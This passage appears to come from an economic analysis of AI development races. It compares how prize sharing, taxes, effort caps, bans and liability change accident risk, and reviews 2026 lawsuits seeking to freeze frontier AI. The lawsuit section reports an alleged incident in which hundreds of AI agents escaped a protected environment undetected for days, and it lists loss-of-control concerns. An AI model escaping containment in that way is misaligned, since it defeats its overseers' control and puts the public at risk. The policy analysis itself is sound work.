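y = (1 − 2σ) / (3 − 4σ)

Giving the loser 25% of the prize lowers the risk of an accident from 33% to 25%, and giving the loser 40% lowers it to 14%. With an equal split, neither firm has any reason to hurry. The risk depends on the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs after a safe race, relative to what the winner would lose in an accident. With a 25% share, that gap falls from 100 to 50, but the winner's stake also falls, from 100 to 75, so the benefit is modest.

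A fixed payment avoids that weakness. If the winner owes the loser 25 even after an accident, its stake in safety remains 100, and the risk falls to 17%. But after an accident, the winner needs to get the 25 from some other source, so the judgment-proof problem returns.

The effect of a pledge to share profits depends on who receives the money. If a developer pledged half of its future profits to the public, its victory would be less unequal for everyone else, but its rivals would still get nothing by losing, so L would stay at zero and both firms would race as before. A pledge to share profits with rivals would slow them down and, at a share of 25%, raise each firm's expected payoff from 33.3 to 37.5. The pledge would have to be binding before the race, because the winner would no longer want to pay. A contract would not be enough if the prize were so large that the winner could defy the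 courts.

Firms could get the same effect by owning parts of each other. Each would need a third of the other to reproduce the 75–25 split, because some of the loser's income flows back to the winner through the winner's stake in the loser. This assumes that each firm's managers act for the shareholders other than the rival firm. But firms that share profits also have less reason to compete on price and quality, and in Konrad's examples such shareholdings could hurt the customer.

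Antitrust law may also hinder a direct agreement to slow down. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action in a California federal court in September 2026. They argue that the companies' leaders illegally coordinated a slowdown by publicly endorsing Amodei's essay, and that slower progress makes a paid subscription less valuable. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

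Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow some conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. The plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, so a slowdown required by law would avoid their complaint.

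### Taxes, caps and bans

A tax on the winner's profits reduces V, so with L at zero it leaves the risk at 33%. A fixed charge of 50 for winning, which the winner owes even if it then has an accident, lowers the risk to 17%. The government has to know roughly what the prize is worth, because nobody would want to win if the charge exceeded 100.

A tax on risk could reduce it as much as full liability. If the winner paid 10,000 times its chance of an accident, the risk would fall to 0.33%, and the authority could collect the tax before any disaster happened. But it would have to measure both the chance of an accident and the harm one would cause. Weil contrasts this with carbon emissions, where each tonne does about the same damage. Nobody can say as clearly how much one decision by an AI developer adds to the chance of catastrophe.

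To cap effort, the government must observe speed but does not need to know the value of the prize. With a limit of 5%, both firms would move at 5% and each would expect 47.5, compared with 33.3 in an unrestricted race. They might welcome the cap and still want to break it, since a firm that secretly sped up to 18% would expect 64. If inspectors caught one cheat in five, the fine would have to be above about 83 to deter cheating.

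The common rule on research shares that Gan studies is a cap of this kind. A government could cap the danger instead of the speed. In the AI Futures Project example that Gan draws on, outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it, which lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. The scheme needs assessors who can measure the risk.

The most direct remedy is to ban anyone from taking the prize. This is simple when the state awards it, as with a patent or factory licence, because the state can refuse. A lead in AI comes from customers and from the technology itself, so a ban would have to stop firms from using what they had built. If a winner could evade the ban one time in ten, the prize would still be worth 10 on average. With no other penalty, the firms that still raced would run the same 33% risk. A fine of just over 11 each time the ban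 held would make winning worthless on average.

A ban also gives up the technology's benefits, so the government has to judge whether the harm outweighs them. Like a tax or a cap, a ban binds only contestants within the government's reach. Weil suggests that countries could agree by treaty to enforce one another's liability judgments, but doubts that this is feasible. When the contestants are states, only other states can enforce the rules.

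### Which harm each remedy corrects

A remedy that helps with one kind of harm can make another worse. The illustrative model gives the following accident risks when each harm is 100 and the winner can always pay:

| Harm | No remedy | Winner pays for the harm to others | Tax takes half the prize | Loser gets 25% of a safe prize | Winner owes loser 25 in any case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being beaten hurts the loser | 67% | About 0% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
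| An accident hurts the loser | 50% | 17% | 100% | 50% | 25% |
| An accident hurts both firms | 20% | 11% | 14% | 13% | 10% |
| An accident hurts bystanders | 33% | 17% | 33% | 25% | 17% |

The tax makes the first two races much more dangerous. If a firm will lose 100 by being beaten, it has to win even if the prize is small, and shrinking the prize only gives it less reason to avoid an accident. Sharing a safe prize can raise the risk in the same way, and does so whenever a firm loses more than half the value of the prize by being beaten.

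Compensating the loser works far better, because it removes the fear of losing that drives the race. But the law rarely provides compensation, since a firm that loses customers to a better product usually has no legal claim. If the government paid it instead, the loser's fear would be removed, but the winner would pay nothing.

Only liability, or a tax or cap based on the harm, responds to how much bystanders would suffer. Sharing the prize lowers their risk as a side effect, and by the same amount whether they stand to lose 100 or 10,000. Every remedy in the table helps with a shared disaster, because the firms also stand to lose from it. If enforced, a 10% cap would keep the risk at or below 10% in all four rows, but it would not compensate the loser of the first race.

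### Outsiders who go to court

Bystanders can sue without waiting for a government to set a tax or a cap. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups, Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

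The suit rests on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively
- building AGI or superintelligence
- deploying advanced AI that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying AI that breaks into other people's computers
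- deploying AI that its developers could lose control of

The plaintiffs also call this conduct a public nuisance, meaning harm to the public's health or enjoyment. They quote the companies' leaders on the danger and describe incidents that resemble Weil's near misses. They say that hundreds of AI agents escaped from a protected environment in the July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and that OpenAI did not find out for days. These are allegations, and as of 13 November, Bot Mutiny had found no ruling and no defendant had filed a response.

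An order to stop does not depend on what a company can pay, so it avoids the judgment-proof problem. It also lets outsiders act before a catastrophe. The groups claim they had to divert money and staff from other work to deal with the threat, which gives them a loss of their own to sue over. A single villager who bore a tiny part of the harm would rarely have found it worthwhile to sue.

But a court can stop only the companies before it, and Chinese developers are not among the defendants. In the illustrative model, stopping five of seven equal firms lowers the accident risk from 46% to 33%, because the remaining two still race each other. The court would also have to decide whether the expected harm justifies losing the benefits, as a government would before imposing a ban.

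Other plaintiffs have asked for narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion is still pending, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight states sued OpenAI in October, asking for financial penalties and a ban on self-improving models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values. These orders would allow development on conditions that a company could meet by becoming safer, but a judge would need some way to verify that it had.

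After Florida filed its lawsuit, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The timing does not show that the lawsuit caused the pause. OpenAI's spokesperson called for safety policies that "apply to the entire AI industry – not just one company", which is what a contestant would want if it had to slow down while its rivals kept going.
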